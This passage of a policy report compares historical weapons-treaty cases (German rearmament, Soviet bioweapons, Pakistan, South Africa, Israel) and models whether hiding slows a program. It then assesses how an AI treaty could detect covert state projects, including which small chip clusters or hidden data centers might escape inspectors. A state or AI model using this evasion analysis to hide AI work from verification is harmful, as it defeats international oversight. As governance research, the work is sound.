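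A comparison within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing Iraq with the United States, but not all of them, since Germany changed its government, went through the Depression and recovered from it in the same few years. The figures support the fairly narrow conclusions that removing the inspectors did not by itself set off a buildup and that the legal ban did not by itself prevent one. They cannot show how fast Germany would have rearmed in the 1920s without any inspectors, or how fast Hitler could have rearmed with inspectors still there in 1933.

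### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons that use living organisms or toxins to cause disease. The Soviet Union joined it and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. But the convention created no body to carry out inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

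The Soviet Union enlarged its bioweapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. FAS's *Biological Weapons* dates the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that did much of the work, to 1973. It estimates that the whole program employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak, roughly four times as many as Iraq's nuclear program. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014), a researcher who had interviewed Soviet officials and scientists testified that Biopreparat and three ministries had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large test site. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar count and says that the violation lasted nearly two decades.

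The Soviet biological weapons program was hidden from a treaty, yet the state could still mobilize for it, as it had for its first atomic bomb. The program needed a civilian cover story but did not have to keep inspectors out of any building. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, American intelligence on the program was meager and often of doubtful value in the 1970s. The first major defector did not leave until 1989.

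Inspectors might not have kept the program small. The Soviet Union was a closed country and a nuclear superpower, so others had few ways to punish it whatever inspectors found. Biological work is also easier to pass off as civilian than uranium enrichment, because the same fermenters can make vaccines. Still, the case shows that signing a treaty did not by itself restrain a large state, which makes it the nearest precedent for an AI treaty without inspectors.

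### Pakistan and its suppliers

Pakistan was in nearly the reverse position. It never joined the NPT, so its bomb program broke no treaty and it could build whatever it liked at home. Its main enrichment plant, at Kahuta near Islamabad, was outside safeguards, and the army guarded it. In 1979, a group of men beat up the French ambassador when he drove out to see the area.

But Pakistan could not make most of what the plant needed. A. Q. Khan, the engineer whose network later supplied Libya, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a European enrichment company. He came home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knew which firms made the parts. Export controls covered complete centrifuges and other items designed specially for nuclear use, so Pakistani buyers ordered the machines in pieces that also had ordinary industrial uses, such as valves, steel tubes and electrical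 equipment, and lied about their purpose.

Pakistan's purchase of inverters shows how the controls worked in practice. Centrifuges need these devices to supply electricity at a high and steady frequency. In the late 1970s Pakistan bought a batch from a British company, supposedly for a textile mill. A member of Parliament asked about the sale, and the government tightened its rules before the company could ship a second batch. Pakistan then tried to buy components through Canada to assemble its own inverters. Each time a government closed one route, the buyers had to find another supplier or a Pakistani workshop that could learn to make the part.

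Controls worked better against large single items, such as the reprocessing plant that France withheld. Khan's review in *CISS Insight* points out that Pakistan had even accepted IAEA safeguards on the plant, at French insistence. A state can buy a centrifuge hall part by part, but buying a reprocessing plant that way is much harder when only a few companies know how to build one.

Pakistan began its centrifuge work in the mid-1970s and had the components of a bomb by the late 1980s. It is hard to say how much of that time it spent getting around suppliers' export rules, because its industrial base was small and it would have needed years under any rules. It also had a stolen design, which saved it much of the experimenting that Iraq's engineers had to do.

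Pakistan also had some reason to fear an attack on Kahuta. Narang writes that Washington warned Pakistan of a possible imminent strike by India or Israel, and he counts the warning as part of the American shelter. Khan replies in a review that nobody has shown that either country was going to attack, and that India could hardly have done so without Pakistan striking back. Either way, Pakistan still built a large plant at a single site near its capital. Supply controls were the main outside constraint on its program, and they affected how Pakistan built it more than how large it became.

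### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa was under an international arms embargo from 1977 and had lost most of its nuclear partners. The United States stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor, and South Africa lost its seat on the IAEA's governing board. But it had two advantages over Pakistan. It mined its own uranium, much of it as a by-product of gold, and its scientists had developed their own enrichment process, which spun uranium gas through narrow tubes. The process used a lot of electricity, which the country could generate from its plentiful, cheap coal.

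Sources disagree about when South Africa's nuclear weapons program began and how ambitious it was. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites a 1983 American intelligence report, according to which South Africa launched the program in 1973 and told its scientists to work on several designs, including a hydrogen bomb. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the program, said that the government decided in 1974 to build a "limited nuclear deterrent capability". IAEA inspectors later described a limited program as well.

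South Africa's arsenal fits de Klerk's description better. The country finished six bombs and part of a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tons of TNT, about as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The six bombs needed at least 300 kilograms of this uranium, equal to twenty years of planned output from Iraq's plant at Tarmiya. The bombs used the simplest known design, which wastes uranium but works without a nuclear test.

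In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had drilled deep shafts to prepare for a nuclear test. The Soviet Union told the United States, and within weeks several governments were pressing South Africa to stop. It abandoned the site and hid its weapons work afterwards. Narang told MIT that foreign intelligence agencies also covered the country poorly because it was in the Southern Hemisphere.

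SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the program as not a very big secret, since most analysts in and out of government assumed in the 1980s that it existed.

South Africa's is the one program here that seems to have been small mostly by choice. Its planners intended to reveal the bombs to Western governments if Soviet-backed forces threatened to overrun the country, so that those governments would step in. A handful of bombs was enough for that, and the planners did not expect to fight a nuclear war. The threat of punishment made South Africa give up its test and say nothing, and the embargo made it rely on its own technology, but neither seems to have prevented it from building the force it wanted.

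In February 1990, de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed. South Africa did not have to declare its hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium until it joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. SIPRI calls that declaration the first official sign of the program. The treaty did not require South Africa to describe past weapons work, and officials kept quiet about it until March 1993, partly because they feared confrontational inspections like those under way in Iraq. So the treaty regime affected South Africa's secrecy most after the weapons were gone.

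### The American visits to Dimona

Israel started building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, ten years before the NPT existed. France supplied the reactor and helped with an underground plant to extract the plutonium. Norway sold the heavy water on condition that Israel use it peacefully, but hardly used its right to check. Argentina sold uranium. Other countries controlled almost everything Israel needed, but they were willing to sell it.

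American intelligence did not identify Israel's reactor at Dimona until 1960. Israel then said publicly that it was for peaceful research. President Kennedy wanted proof, and in 1963 he warned Israel's leaders that American support would suffer if he could not get reliable information about the reactor. Because Israel increasingly depended on that support, it let American scientists visit about once a year from 1961 to 1969.

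No treaty gave the visitors any rights. The Israelis chose the dates and the route, kept the visits short, and did not allow the Americans to bring their own instruments. By several accounts they also bricked up the elevators to the underground plant before the visitors arrived. The teams reported finding no evidence of weapons work, although some members said they could not rule it out. Most historians believe that Israel assembled its first bombs around the time of the war of June 1967, while the visits were continuing.

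The visits worked somewhat like the early inspections at Tuwaitha. They made Israel disguise part of a building and prepare a false account of what the reactor was for, but they did not make it build a smaller reactor or choose a worse process. The scientists might have learned more if Washington had insisted on longer, unannounced visits, but it was increasingly unwilling to. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not announce its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it about them, and the visits then ended.

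Israel risked losing an ally's help, a different danger from sanctions or an air raid. An ally can ask for access that an enemy would never get, but it also has more to lose from what it finds.

### What kept a program small

Outsiders restricted German rearmament before 1927 more severely than any other program in the first table, and it was the only one where inspectors could go anywhere. This is decent evidence that inspectors with full access can keep a program small, because the things Germany failed to keep or make at home were mainly those that inspectors could easily find, such as tanks, aircraft and arms factories. Germany did hide hundreds of thousands of rifles, which were easy to conceal.

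However, those inspectors came from the armies that had just won the war, and Allied troops were still occupying the Rhineland. The troops were due to leave the area around Cologne in January 1925, but the Allies kept them there for another year because the inspectors had found violations. Germany met some of the Allies' demands so that the troops would leave. None of these cases shows what inspectors with the same access could do if nobody were prepared to act on their reports.

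The legal ban mattered less, but it restrained some governments more than others. In 1920s Germany, a violation could embarrass a minister in parliament or drive away a company's foreign customers. Soviet officials had no free press or private firms to worry about, and by 1934 Hitler had none that could resist him.

Supply controls can constrain a state that never agreed to limit its program, as they did Pakistan. They would have done little against German aircraft production or the Soviet biological weapons program, because both countries could make nearly everything they needed. Their effect depends on what a state has to import, and a rich industrial state may have to import very little.

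The threat of punishment had some effect in every case except perhaps the Soviet one. Usually it made a state hide or delay the most visible step, such as South Africa's test, Israel's announcement or Germany's conscription law, while the rest of the program continued. It limited a program's size only in Germany in the 1920s, when the Allies had both troops there and inspectors to tell them what to demand. In 1933 France knew roughly how many soldiers Germany had and was still the stronger power, but it had no public proof and no partner to act with. In the spring of 1934 the British Foreign Office admitted that it had been inclined to take the German violations for granted, and proposed to legalize them.

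## Does hiding slow a program?

In most of these cases, the threat of punishment made a state hide or postpone its most visible step. Narang thinks hiding usually also makes a program take longer to finish. He told MIT News that hiding a weapons program "forces inefficiencies into the process" and gives other governments time to detect it.

The concealment penalty is the extra time and cost, or the lost scale, that a program bears because it must hide. The argument that there is such a penalty has four premises:

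1. Discovery before completion is costly to the state.
2. Larger and faster programs are easier to notice.
3. A state that breaks a ban therefore keeps its program small or uses slower methods.
4. The smaller scale or slower methods delay completion.

All four claims are plausible, especially for a small state without a powerful ally. But the third follows from the first two only with a further assumption, and the evidence usually offered for the fourth has several other explanations.

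### The cost of discovery

Discovery has often led to military strikes or sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. Narang told MIT that when outsiders discover a hidden program, the most likely result is a crisis in which great powers try to end the program.

But North Korea built the bomb even after inspectors caught it. Baker recounts that after the country accepted safeguards in 1992, the IAEA's initial inspections showed it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the NPT in 2003. Its first nuclear test failed in 2006, and a test in 2009 succeeded. Narang believes it could not have got the bomb without China's protection. No government was willing to impose a penalty strong enough to stop the program.

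An attack can also motivate the people who survive it. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, has studied why some bomb projects finish quickly and others fail. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he writes that Iraq's scientists were so angry about the Israeli raid of 1981 that they responded enthusiastically when Saddam ordered a bomb. Hymans expected an attack on Iran to do the same. After the killing of one young Iranian chemical engineer, many students at the country's top universities reportedly switched to nuclear physics and engineering.

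Hymans himself says the enthusiasm in Iraq faded as Saddam's government bullied and divided its scientists. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. So an attack may well raise morale, but that does little to help a state that has lost its only plant.

How carefully a government hides a program depends on the punishment it expects. If it counts on a protector, or thinks its rivals will do nothing, it has little reason to give up speed for secrecy. Even a government that fears punishment may not want to go slowly, because discovery usually does less harm near the end of a project than at the beginning. A state that already has enough material for a bomb can try to assemble one before others respond. Syria did not have that option, because it had only a reactor that had never run.

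### Size and the chance of being noticed

All else being equal, a larger program is almost certainly easier to notice, because it has more buildings, suppliers and employees who might talk. But other differences between programs have often mattered more than size. Iraq's nuclear program employed about 7,000 people, yet Hymans points out that the IAEA and Western intelligence services discovered it only at the end of the Gulf War. The Soviet biological weapons program was roughly four times as large, and outsiders knew little about it for more than a decade. Foreign intelligence services found the much smaller nuclear programs in Libya and Syria.

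Whether inspectors found a program also depended more on where they could go than on the program's size. Baker's review lists secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria that the IAEA missed under its older safeguards. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. These efforts ranged from laboratory work to full-scale enrichment plants, but all took place outside the declared sites that inspectors visited.

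The same safeguards seem to have worked well at declared sites. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards, though Iraq's 1990 plan to use its inspected reactor fuel was nearly an exception. The safeguards thus seem to have pushed violators from declared plants to secret ones, but did not require the secret plants to be small.

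Inspectors can find very small traces once they know where to look. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. States had tipped it off about at least some of these sites. The protocol also helped it uncover past experiments in South Korea and Egypt, which were small research efforts rather than weapons programs.

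The protocol has hardly been tested against larger secret plants. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run one while the protocol applied to it. This could mean that the protocol deters such attempts or merely that few states wanted to try. Inspections under the protocol also take a long time to produce a conclusion. At the end of 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force for undeclared material or activities.

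R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who once advised the State Department, poses a more serious challenge to the link between size and discovery. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or goods that export controls could stop. He also considers a secret centrifuge program extremely hard to detect.

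Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. By his estimate, the plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. By contrast, Y-12 needed about 10,000 women at its control panels alone.

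Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technology that many or most developing countries could now assemble. Decades earlier, Union Carbide, the company that ran K-25, had told the American government that building a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult". Its study, which the National Security Archive has published, added that a less developed country would probably need help from more experienced ones to do it quickly.

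If Kemp is right, a state can keep its plant small and still get a bomb in a reasonable time. The tradeoff between speed and secrecy would then be much less severe than it was for Iraq in 1981, when the method it could manage required huge machines.

However, Kemp's evidence is only about making centrifuges. To build a bomb, a state must also find uranium, turn it into gas, and design and build the weapon. Many of the countries he studied, such as Italy and Sweden, never built one. They were also free to develop enrichment for civil use, so their experience is weak evidence of how long the work takes when a state has to hide it.

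A small plant can also be found by means other than its heat or emissions. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain to hold only about 3,000 centrifuges, and foreign intelligence services still discovered it before it was running. Kemp makes a good case that inspectors cannot rely on sensing a small plant from a distance, but his case that such a plant will stay hidden is weaker, because the state still has to recruit people, buy goods and dig tunnels.

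### When going slowly pays

If larger programs are easier to notice, a violator that wants to avoid discovery has a reason to stay small. But a small program takes longer, which gives outsiders more time to find it. Whether staying small is safer depends on how quickly the risk of discovery rises with size.

This example uses numbers invented for this report to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a hidden project needs 30 units of work. A program of size *s* completes *s* units a year, so it takes 30/*s* years. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the yearly rate at which outsiders find programs that are still hidden. The chance of detection over *T* years is then 1 − e<sup>−*hT*</sup>. For example, if the hazard rate is 0.3, the chance of detection is 26 percent over one year and 59 percent over three.

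The table gives the chance of detection before completion under three different assumptions about the yearly risk.

| Size | Years to finish | Risk proportional to size (*h* = 0.03*s*) | Risk rising with the square of size (*h* = 0.01*s*²) | Same risk at any size (*h* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 59% | 45% | 78% |
| 5 | 6 | 59% | 78% | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 59% | 95% | 26% |

If the yearly risk of being caught is proportional to a program's size, going slowly doesn't make a violator safer, because halving the size halves the yearly risk but doubles the number of years. A violator that chooses size 2 over size 10 waits 12 more years and is just as likely to be caught. This assumption would be roughly right if the main danger were that an employee might talk, and every employee were equally likely to do so in a given year. A thousand people working for three years would then have as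 many chances to talk as two hundred people working for fifteen.

If the risk of detection rises with the square of a program's size, going slowly does reduce it. The small program has a 45 percent chance of detection and the large one a 95 percent chance. Risk could rise in roughly this way if a small plant fits in an existing building and runs on the ordinary power supply, while a large one needs a new site and its own power line. It could also do so if suppliers ignore small orders but ask questions about big ones.

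If the risk of exposure is the same at any size, staying small is a mistake. A senior official who knows about the whole project can reveal it whether it employs a hundred people or ten thousand, as Hussein Kamel did when he left Iraq. The best protection is to finish before he defects, and a larger project can finish sooner.

Real programs face all of these dangers at once, so the safest size may be somewhere in the middle. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 plus 0.01*s*², where *s* is the program's size. A program of size 1 takes 30 years and a program of size 10 takes three, and each has a 96 percent chance of detection. A program of size 3 takes ten years and has an 85 percent chance of detection.

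The third premise therefore needs the extra assumption that the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to size. Nobody has measured this for real weapons programs, and too few cases are known to estimate it with any confidence. The relationship probably also varies with the enrichment method and who is looking.

Two simplifications in the illustration affect the result. It assumes that twice as many workers finish in half the time, but some steps, such as testing whether a centrifuge keeps running for months, take about as long however many people work on them. A large program therefore gains less speed for its extra risk, which makes a smaller one more attractive. The illustration also assumes that detection doesn't improve. If inspections or satellites get better every year, a 15-year project will be much harder to hide at the end than at the start.

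Kemp's small centrifuge plant reduces the work a project requires but doesn't change how risk rises with size. If better technology cuts the project from 30 units of work to 10, and risk still rises as the square of size, a program of size 2 now takes five years and has an 18 percent chance of detection. The state would still have a reason to stay small, but it would lose much less time.

A government also has to decide how much delay it will accept to lower its chance of detection. In the case where going slowly helps, size 2 takes 12 years longer than size 10 and cuts the chance of detection by 50 percentage points. A state that expects no war for a generation might accept that delay. Saddam chose speed in August 1990, when he was about to face an American-led coalition and ordered a bomb to be built within six months.

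Like the Soviet Union with its biological weapons, Iraq relied on cover stories even before 1990 instead of keeping its program small. A cover story lets a state hide what a large plant is for, as long as nobody can go in and check. Iraq's experience better supports the other half of the premise, because the ban was one reason it chose a slow, outdated enrichment method.

### How long projects have taken

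Three groupings of past projects seem relevant to whether hiding delays completion. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 dedicated bomb projects and compares those begun before 1970 with those begun after. Baker lists seven states that sought nuclear weapons while members of the NPT, all among Hymans's 17. Narang sorts a slightly different list of 19 states by strategy. The last column of the table uses Hymans's dates throughout.

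| Group | Projects | Got the bomb | Years taken by those that got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun 1942 to 1964 | 7 | 7 | 3 to 15 |
| Begun 1970 to 2001 | 10 | 3 | 5 to 29 |
| Not NPT members during the project | 10 | 9 | 3 to 18 |
| NPT members for at least part of it | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| Sprinters | 6 | 6 | 3 to 10 |
| Sheltered states | 3 | 3 | 15 to 29 |
| Hiders | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Hymans measures a nuclear weapons project from when a state's leaders decide to seek a bomb until the state's first successful test, its first usable weapon if it does not test, or the point when it gives up. By his count, successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones took about 17.

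He warns that such lists are unreliable, though he says other lists show the same basic trend. Some of his choices are debatable. He gives Israel 15 years, but most historians think it had its first bombs by 1967, which would make it nine. He also leaves Iran's outcome open. Changing either choice would not remove the difference between the two periods.

The extra ten years may not be the result of hiding from the NPT, which took effect in 1970. Only three of the later projects succeeded, and two of them, Pakistan's (18 years) and South Africa's (five years), broke no treaty because neither country was then a member. North Korea, which took 29 years, was a member for part of its project but succeeded six years after it left. The average of 17 years therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to build a bomb in violation of a treaty.

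The comparison by membership is more relevant. Nine of the ten projects by nonmembers succeeded, with Brazil the exception. None of the seven members got the bomb while in the treaty. But seven of the nine successful nonmember projects began before there was a treaty to join. Among projects begun since 1970, two of three by nonmembers succeeded, as did one of seven by members, after that country left the treaty. The gap remains, but it is based on only ten cases.

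Treaty membership may also have affected whether programs succeeded without affecting their speed. Some members stopped their programs because they lost a reactor or a war, or because an ally lost patience with them. Those outcomes are evidence that breaking a ban is dangerous, but not that hiding slows the work.

The results by strategy have a similar problem, because a state's strategy and its outcome both partly reflect how strong it was to begin with. Narang argues that strategy affects a state's likelihood of success, and nine of the ten hiders failed. But in his theory a state sprints because others cannot stop it and hides because they can, so a sprinter would probably have done better than a hider even if both had used the same methods.

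The times in the table also suggest that fear of discovery was not the main cause of delay. South Africa, the one successful hider, finished faster than four of the six sprinters, and the sheltered states, which had less reason to fear punishment, took longest.

One possible reason is that slow hidden programs rarely finish, because outsiders have more time to find them. South Africa's speed may be part of why it succeeded. If so, the average completion time of successful hidden programs will look short even if hiding slows most programs down, because the slowest ones fail and have no completion time to include.

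The lists also omit any program that nobody discovered or revealed. This would make hiding look more dangerous than it is if the missing programs succeeded, and safer if they failed.

### Management, technology and foreign help

Hymans attributes the slowdown since 1970 mainly to bad management. He argues that in the first four nuclear states, even the Soviet Union under Stalin, scientists and engineers largely controlled how they worked and could base decisions on evidence. Most later projects were in states where a ruler could easily interfere in technical decisions and reward loyalty over competence. According to an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, he thinks leaders in such states have relied on scientists' greed and fear, which leaves the scientists alienated and the bureaucrats afraid to take responsibility.

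China appears to be a counterexample. Mao's government was as intrusive as any, yet China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after its project began and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from political interference. Hymans argues that under an ordinary manager, the project would still have been unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and sent many scientists to work on farms.

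That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. A historian who knows that a project succeeded can easily see its manager as wise. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to judge each project's management without knowing how the project ended, or at least judge it by signs that were visible at the start.

Hymans has a better argument against the idea that later states were too poor to succeed. At the start of their projects, the states that failed had higher incomes per person, on average, than those that succeeded. Iraq spent heavily and produced almost nothing. But money is only one part of state capacity, and Iraq could not quickly have bought the experience of a company like DuPont, even if everyone had been willing to sell it.

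Changes in technology make the slowdown harder to explain. Later projects could use published science and better machine tools, and most of the states involved had already run a research reactor, experience the Americans, Soviets and British lacked when they began. Hymans also doubts that the choice between uranium and plutonium explains the difference, since states have succeeded both quickly and slowly with each. Kemp agrees that technology stopped being the main obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, about when projects began to take longer.

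Hymans and Kemp disagree about how often bad management holds projects back. Hymans expects it to ruin or delay most projects in developing countries. Kemp told MIT News that internal weaknesses seem to have held back only Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. They disagree partly because they count different states. Kemp found that many states have managed to make a centrifuge, while Hymans counts only those that went on to seek a bomb.

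Foreign help also complicates the comparison. Britain contributed to the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies copied from it, and France built much of what Israel needed. Libya later bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant, and inspectors found much of it still in its packing crates. Hymans concludes that help speeds up a well-run project and does little for a badly run one. Libya fits this view, but it also received a different kind of help. France could send engineers to Dimona for years, whereas the smugglers who supplied Libya could not openly send a company to install the machines.

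Hymans attributes little of the slowdown to the NPT. He points out that its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when projects had already been slow for two decades. He reasons that evading inspectors can hardly have held back Iraq's program, since they could not find it.

This is convincing about inspections, but less so about the treaty as a whole. A ban can slow a program even if no inspector ever visits. Iraq had to do without foreign plant designers and slightly enriched uranium because it could not admit what it wanted them for. Hymans counts Iraq's dependence on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers" among the program's weaknesses, but a state that could have bought openly would have had better suppliers.

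Secrecy can also protect bad managers, as it may have done in Iraq. In the late 1940s Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, gave an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter a secretive laboratory on a remote island to develop controlled nuclear fusion. Richter announced success to Perón after about four years, but he had misread his experiment. No treaty forbade the work, and other physicists could probably have exposed the mistake much sooner if Richter had been required to show them his results. A state violating a treaty has to keep such critics out even if its ruler wants to hear from them.

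### Where hiding would cost time

Hiding slows a program only if it interferes with whatever is already limiting its progress. If a state's engineers cannot make one centrifuge run reliably, they are not delayed by secrecy that prevents them from building a thousand. Iraq was in roughly this position for much of the 1980s, when its magnets and separators still had problems and the size of its plants would have mattered only once the machines worked.

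A state with experienced engineers and a tested design is in a different position, because it could build as fast as it could get factories, materials and workers. Hiding would make these harder to get. The Manhattan Project, for example, would have been much slower if it had had to hide from inspectors, because it depended on taking over a huge site and ordering from factories all over the country. The nuclear record contains no example of such a capable state trying to build its first bomb under close inspection, so we don't know how much hiding would slow one down.

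A program can also be delayed because others find it, which is separate from the delay caused by hiding. Foreign Policy In Focus lists several reasons why Iran had no bomb by 2012, including inspections, sanctions, sabotaged components and the killing of scientists. Except for the inspections, these were mostly things other governments did because they knew about the program. Such actions could have slowed it even if Iran had never tried to hide anything.

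Delaying a program can help those governments even when they cannot stop it for good. Shaw explains that one of the two main policies Narang recommends is to slow a program until the country's politics change. South Africa built its first bomb in about five years, and 11 years later a new president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered the bombs destroyed. If hiding or supply controls had delayed the program by another decade, de Klerk might have had no finished weapons to give up.

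## What a covert AI program would have to hide

For a government already capable of building frontier AI, the main limit on a covert project would probably be how many chips it could run unnoticed. The project would also need electricity, buildings, researchers and algorithms, and some of these leave much clearer traces than others.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, divides the checking of an AI treaty into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that the large-scale computing a state reports follows the rules, and that the state isn't doing more in secret. Before 1991, the IAEA competently checked the nuclear activity Iraq declared but failed to detect the activity Iraq hid.

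The paper describes six ways to do these jobs: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three need much more engineering before a state could rely on them against a determined cheat. The other three could start fairly soon, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

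### Chips

New chips are the easiest input to count, because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft agreement, therefore wants inspectors in chip factories. They might install cameras, count components at each stage of production and check that workers dispose of defective parts. China is developing its own chip supply chain, which would need the same inspections. MIRI is optimistic that this monitoring would account for effectively all new chips.

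Companies had already sold millions of chips by 2025, and finding those is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracing chips rather than searching for secret data centers. A hidden data center may be difficult to detect, and developers are getting better at training one system across several sites, so a covert project might not occupy one conspicuous building. Inspectors could begin at once with simple methods, such as visiting data centers, counting the chips and leaving cameras to show whether any are removed.

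A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The time each signal took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so the method depends on how well that key is protected. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could trust the results.

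Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. The simplest check is to switch the chip off and confirm that it draws no power, but that makes it useless to its owner. Another is to have each data center keep a record of its work. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trust, then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run.

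Scher and Thiergart also favor limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections within the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions, but not for taking part efficiently in a much larger training run. This limit would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the owner's code.

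### Power and buildings

An H100 is rated at about 700 watts, and the servers, networking and cooling around it roughly double that. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, more than twice what the power lines to Oak Ridge could deliver in mid-1945. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing power might need only half as much electricity. A project with 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts, closer to the demand of a large factory.

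At the larger size, electricity is a strong signature. Someone has to generate the power and carry it to the site, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Even the smaller project would be harder to power unnoticed than the centrifuge plant Kemp imagined, which he thought could run on a single diesel generator. But inspectors can use electricity consumption only to decide where to look.

Satellite images have a similar weakness, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement to their six methods. Syria's hidden reactor partly supports this caution, but reconnaissance pictures helped inspectors find Iraq's enrichment magnets.

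Someone would then have to go inside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by a judge the host country had accepted. The treaty banning chemical weapons already goes further on paper, since it lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right, so it is hard to say how well it would work against a state with something to hide.

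### Researchers

AI researchers who disappeared into a secret project might leave a gap like the one in physics publications that alerted Flyorov to the American bomb program. MIRI puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and says the number critical to progress is commonly thought to be in the hundreds. MIRI's gut estimate is that frontier algorithms would advance at perhaps a third of their current pace if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them.

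If that is right, inspectors could do a lot by tracking a few hundred people. Scher proposes interviewing researchers and the officials likely to know about a secret project, and having intelligence agencies look for suspicious hiring and chip rentals. Companies that had built frontier systems before the treaty would have auditors working inside them full time. The US government has similarly stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

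Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find a covert project. He proposes paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. He models this on an American program that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. That program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

These incentives would probably work better in some countries than others. The Soviet biological weapons program, despite its size, had no major defector until 1989. Scher also expects that criminalizing the research would cut total effort on frontier AI to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The threat of prison would deter independent researchers more than people working on a project run by their own government.

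AI systems may also take over the research. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people were still important to it but that the balance would probably shift toward AI within several years. A government would then need fewer experts, whose absence others could notice, and would rely more on software, which is easy to copy and hard to find. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement early.

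### Algorithms

An algorithm has almost no physical signature, which makes the draft agreement's restrictions on research hard to check. MIRI also admits that it does not yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to forbid.

The most developed proposal is to check new methods when someone tries to use them on a large scale. A developer who wanted to train a system using more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would submit all the code to inspectors, who could use software to compare it with a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher would add automatic checks of requests to AI systems, to detect their use in such research, and a review of sensitive papers before publication.

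Inspectors would learn a good deal about lawful companies from all this, and a covert project would be unable to test its ideas on the large data centers they watch. But these measures could not cover an undeclared cluster of chips, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

MIRI doubts that limits on chips can do much to stop the research itself. Its evidence is a 2025 study by a colleague, Barnett, of the innovations behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About two-thirds of the innovations were developed with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, the most that the draft agreement lets anyone keep outside a monitored site. MIRI estimates that the proposed chip controls would block only around a third of such innovation, even with perfect enforcement. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method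 that could reliably find every cluster that small.

However, an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large system. Scher cites industry researchers who say this is common, and a study that found that several of the most important advances give different benefits at different scales. A hidden team with few chips could produce many promising ideas and still not know which would work in a large system. So the chip limits would probably delay the testing of new methods more than their invention.

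### How many chips could escape

Several groups have estimated how much computing power a state could hide from inspectors. Their figures appear to differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

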